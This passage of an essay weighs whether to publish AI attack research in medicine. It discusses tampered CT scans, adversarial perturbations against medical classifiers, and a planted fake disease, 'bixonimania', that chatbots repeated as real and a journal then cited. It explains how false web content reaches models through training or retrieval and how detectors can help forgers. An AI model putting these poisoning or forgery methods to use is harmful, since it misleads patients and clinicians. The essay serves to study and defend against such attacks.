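The tampered scans mainly help defenders, who can use them to test detectors or train radiologists. The video is good evidence for a hospital manager who doubts that an intruder could reach a scanner. The code also helps researchers, but it is by far the most useful of the three to a forger.

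The team could have published the scans and the video and shared the code only with researchers who asked for it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a precedent from 2019. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study the threat, and for several months researchers had to email the team to get the largest version. The restriction was partial because the code for building the model was already public.

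### The disease that chatbots believed in

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, ran her experiment on the public internet. In early 2024 she invented bixonimania, a condition that causes sore eyes and pink or darkened eyelids and supposedly comes from the blue light of screens. She told Feltman, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she wanted to show her students how information gets from the web into a language model. Her team posted two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no outside expert has reviewed), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

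Anyone who read the preprints properly should have realised that they were a hoax. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "the lying loser". The second preprint, *Bixonimania* by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), appeared on 6 May. It describes its participants as "made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". It sorts patients into skin types Q to Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI. Its "blue light" has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which people see mostly as green, yellow and red. But it also has the usual parts of a clinical paper, including statistically significant results and a false statement that an ethics board had approved the study.

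By mid-April 2024, chatbots were describing bixonimania as real, according to ThePrint's *Researchers published fake studies on a made-up disease. AI fell for it* (2026). Microsoft's Copilot called it "intriguing and relatively rare", Perplexity claimed that it affected one person in 90,000, and Google's Gemini advised users to see an ophthalmologist. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named bixonimania, which makes them less worrying than an unprompted diagnosis. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

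The falsehood then entered a medical journal. In November 2024, *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 real patients with dark skin around their eyes. One sentence calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light. The journal retracted the article in March 2026 because it cited a fictitious disease. On 10 April 2026, days after *Nature* had described the experiment, the preprint server withdrew the paper by Izgubljenovic and colleagues, which had been online for 23 months. Several chatbots began to give corrected answers after the publicity.

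### Training or web search?

It is not publicly known how each chatbot picked up the claim. The preprints went online on 26 April and 6 May 2024, so they can't be the source of answers from mid-April. A blog post from March is more likely. Companies usually take months to train and release a language model, so a chatbot that repeated a new claim within weeks had probably found it through a web search. Later models could also have learned it during training. Osmanovic Thunström mentions both routes, and in explaining the experiment she emphasises Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that developers use for training.

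A false claim on a web page is data poisoning only if a model is trained on it. If the model finds the page through a web search, its parameters stay the same and the claim is only in the text it retrieves before answering, so taking down the page should stop most of the wrong answers. A model that learned the claim in training may keep repeating it after the page is gone.

### Who took the risk without agreeing to it?

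Osmanovic Thunström took precautions by consulting an ethics adviser, physicians and patients, and by choosing a mild condition. She also picked a name that any doctor should have found absurd, because "mania" is a psychiatric term.

These steps reduced the possible harm, but the people who asked chatbots about their sore eyes had not agreed to take part. Some may have worried about a disease that doesn't exist, and others may have blamed their screens and put off seeing a doctor about an infection. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* classes the case as an incident that caused harm. The entry is weak evidence because it was written by an AI and doesn't identify anyone who was hurt.

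The 250 patients in the *Cureus* study were also affected, through no fault of their own. They had consented to research on dark circles, and the journal retracted the resulting article because of one false reference. Banchhor and colleagues share the blame for citing a paper they can't have read carefully.

Other researchers avoided exposing the public. Mirsky and colleagues did not alter the scans of anyone in treatment, and Alber and colleagues poisoned only their own copy of a training set. But neither approach could have shown whether commercial chatbots and a medical journal would accept an obvious hoax.

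The live experiment could still have ended sooner. Chatbots had repeated the claim by mid-April 2024, seven months before the *Cureus* article appeared. If the team had labelled the preprints as a hoax that summer, the article might never have cited them. Leaving them online showed that researchers would cite them too, but it also prolonged the risk to people unaware of the experiment.

Keeping quiet about a flaw can also expose patients to a risk they haven't agreed to. Nobody had told people with St. Jude pacemakers that their devices had a security flaw, so they could not discuss it with a doctor until someone made it public.

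### When publication helps defenders more

One way to compare these cases is to ask, as Shevlane and Dafoe do, whether a piece of knowledge is more useful to people who want to cause harm or to people who want to prevent it.

Publishing an attack makes the most difference to attackers who have the skill to use it but could not have discovered it themselves. Experts may not need the paper, and complete beginners may not understand it. Releasing the code lets people with less skill use the attack too.

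A warning is worth little to defenders who already know about the problem. Its value also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists and how hard it is to deploy. A company can change a website in one place, whereas replacing the locks in thousands of buildings is slow and expensive.

Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every research group could use it. They suggest asking which decision would be best if the whole field made it.

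They tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI can imitate people. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Their conclusion covers only misuse, so the wider benefits of open science could still justify publishing.

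This reasoning applies well to forged scans, because they exploit doctors' trust in images, but less well to gradient attacks, which exploit the model itself.

| | Gradient attack | Tampering tool | Planted falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers manage without the publication? | Usually, because the basic methods have been public since 2014 | With difficulty in 2019, more easily by 2026 | Yes, anyone can post a fake paper |
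| What else do they need? | A similar model and control of the image | Access to the scan | Very little |
| What can defenders do? | No general repair, but signatures can reveal changes made after capture | Encrypt and sign scans | Correct a known falsehood, but not easily filter out all of them |

For gradient attacks, publishing the method and results probably helps defenders more than attackers. A capable attacker already has PGD, while a hospital may not know that its classifier is vulnerable. Critics have a stronger case against releasing a universal perturbation made for a widely used model, such as the pattern that Wang, Yang and colleagues made for pathology foundation models. Someone could add the pattern to an image without understanding how it works. Supporters can reply that other researchers need it to check whether new models resist it. Researchers could publish the method but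 at first send the pattern only to the model's developer, who could share it with independent testers.

The code for CT-GAN, the tampering tool, is the best candidate for withholding. Hospitals don't need it to start encrypting their scans, and the paper, video and tampered images already make the danger clear. The strongest counterargument is that secrecy would not have lasted, since general-purpose image generators could produce convincing fake X-rays by 2026. But even a few years' delay would have helped if hospitals had used it to secure their networks.

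A public detector for forged scans could also help forgers, who could use it to keep only the forgeries that pass. When the Grover team filtered fake articles this way, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. However, a detector that no outsider has attacked may be much weaker than its developer believes. Giving the detector to independent testers under an agreement would reduce both risks, though it would exclude researchers whom the developer doesn't know or trust.

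Publishing the result of the planted falsehood gave attackers little help, because posting a fake paper takes almost no skill. The publicity also alerted people who rely on chatbots for medical advice, and it led to corrections. Critics can still argue that it drew attention to an easy method that AI companies had not learned to block, and Osmanovic Thunström herself warns that others may use it maliciously. The stronger objection is that the experiment ran too long. A future team could set an end date in advance, then label the fake papers and notify the chatbot companies and any journal that had cited them.
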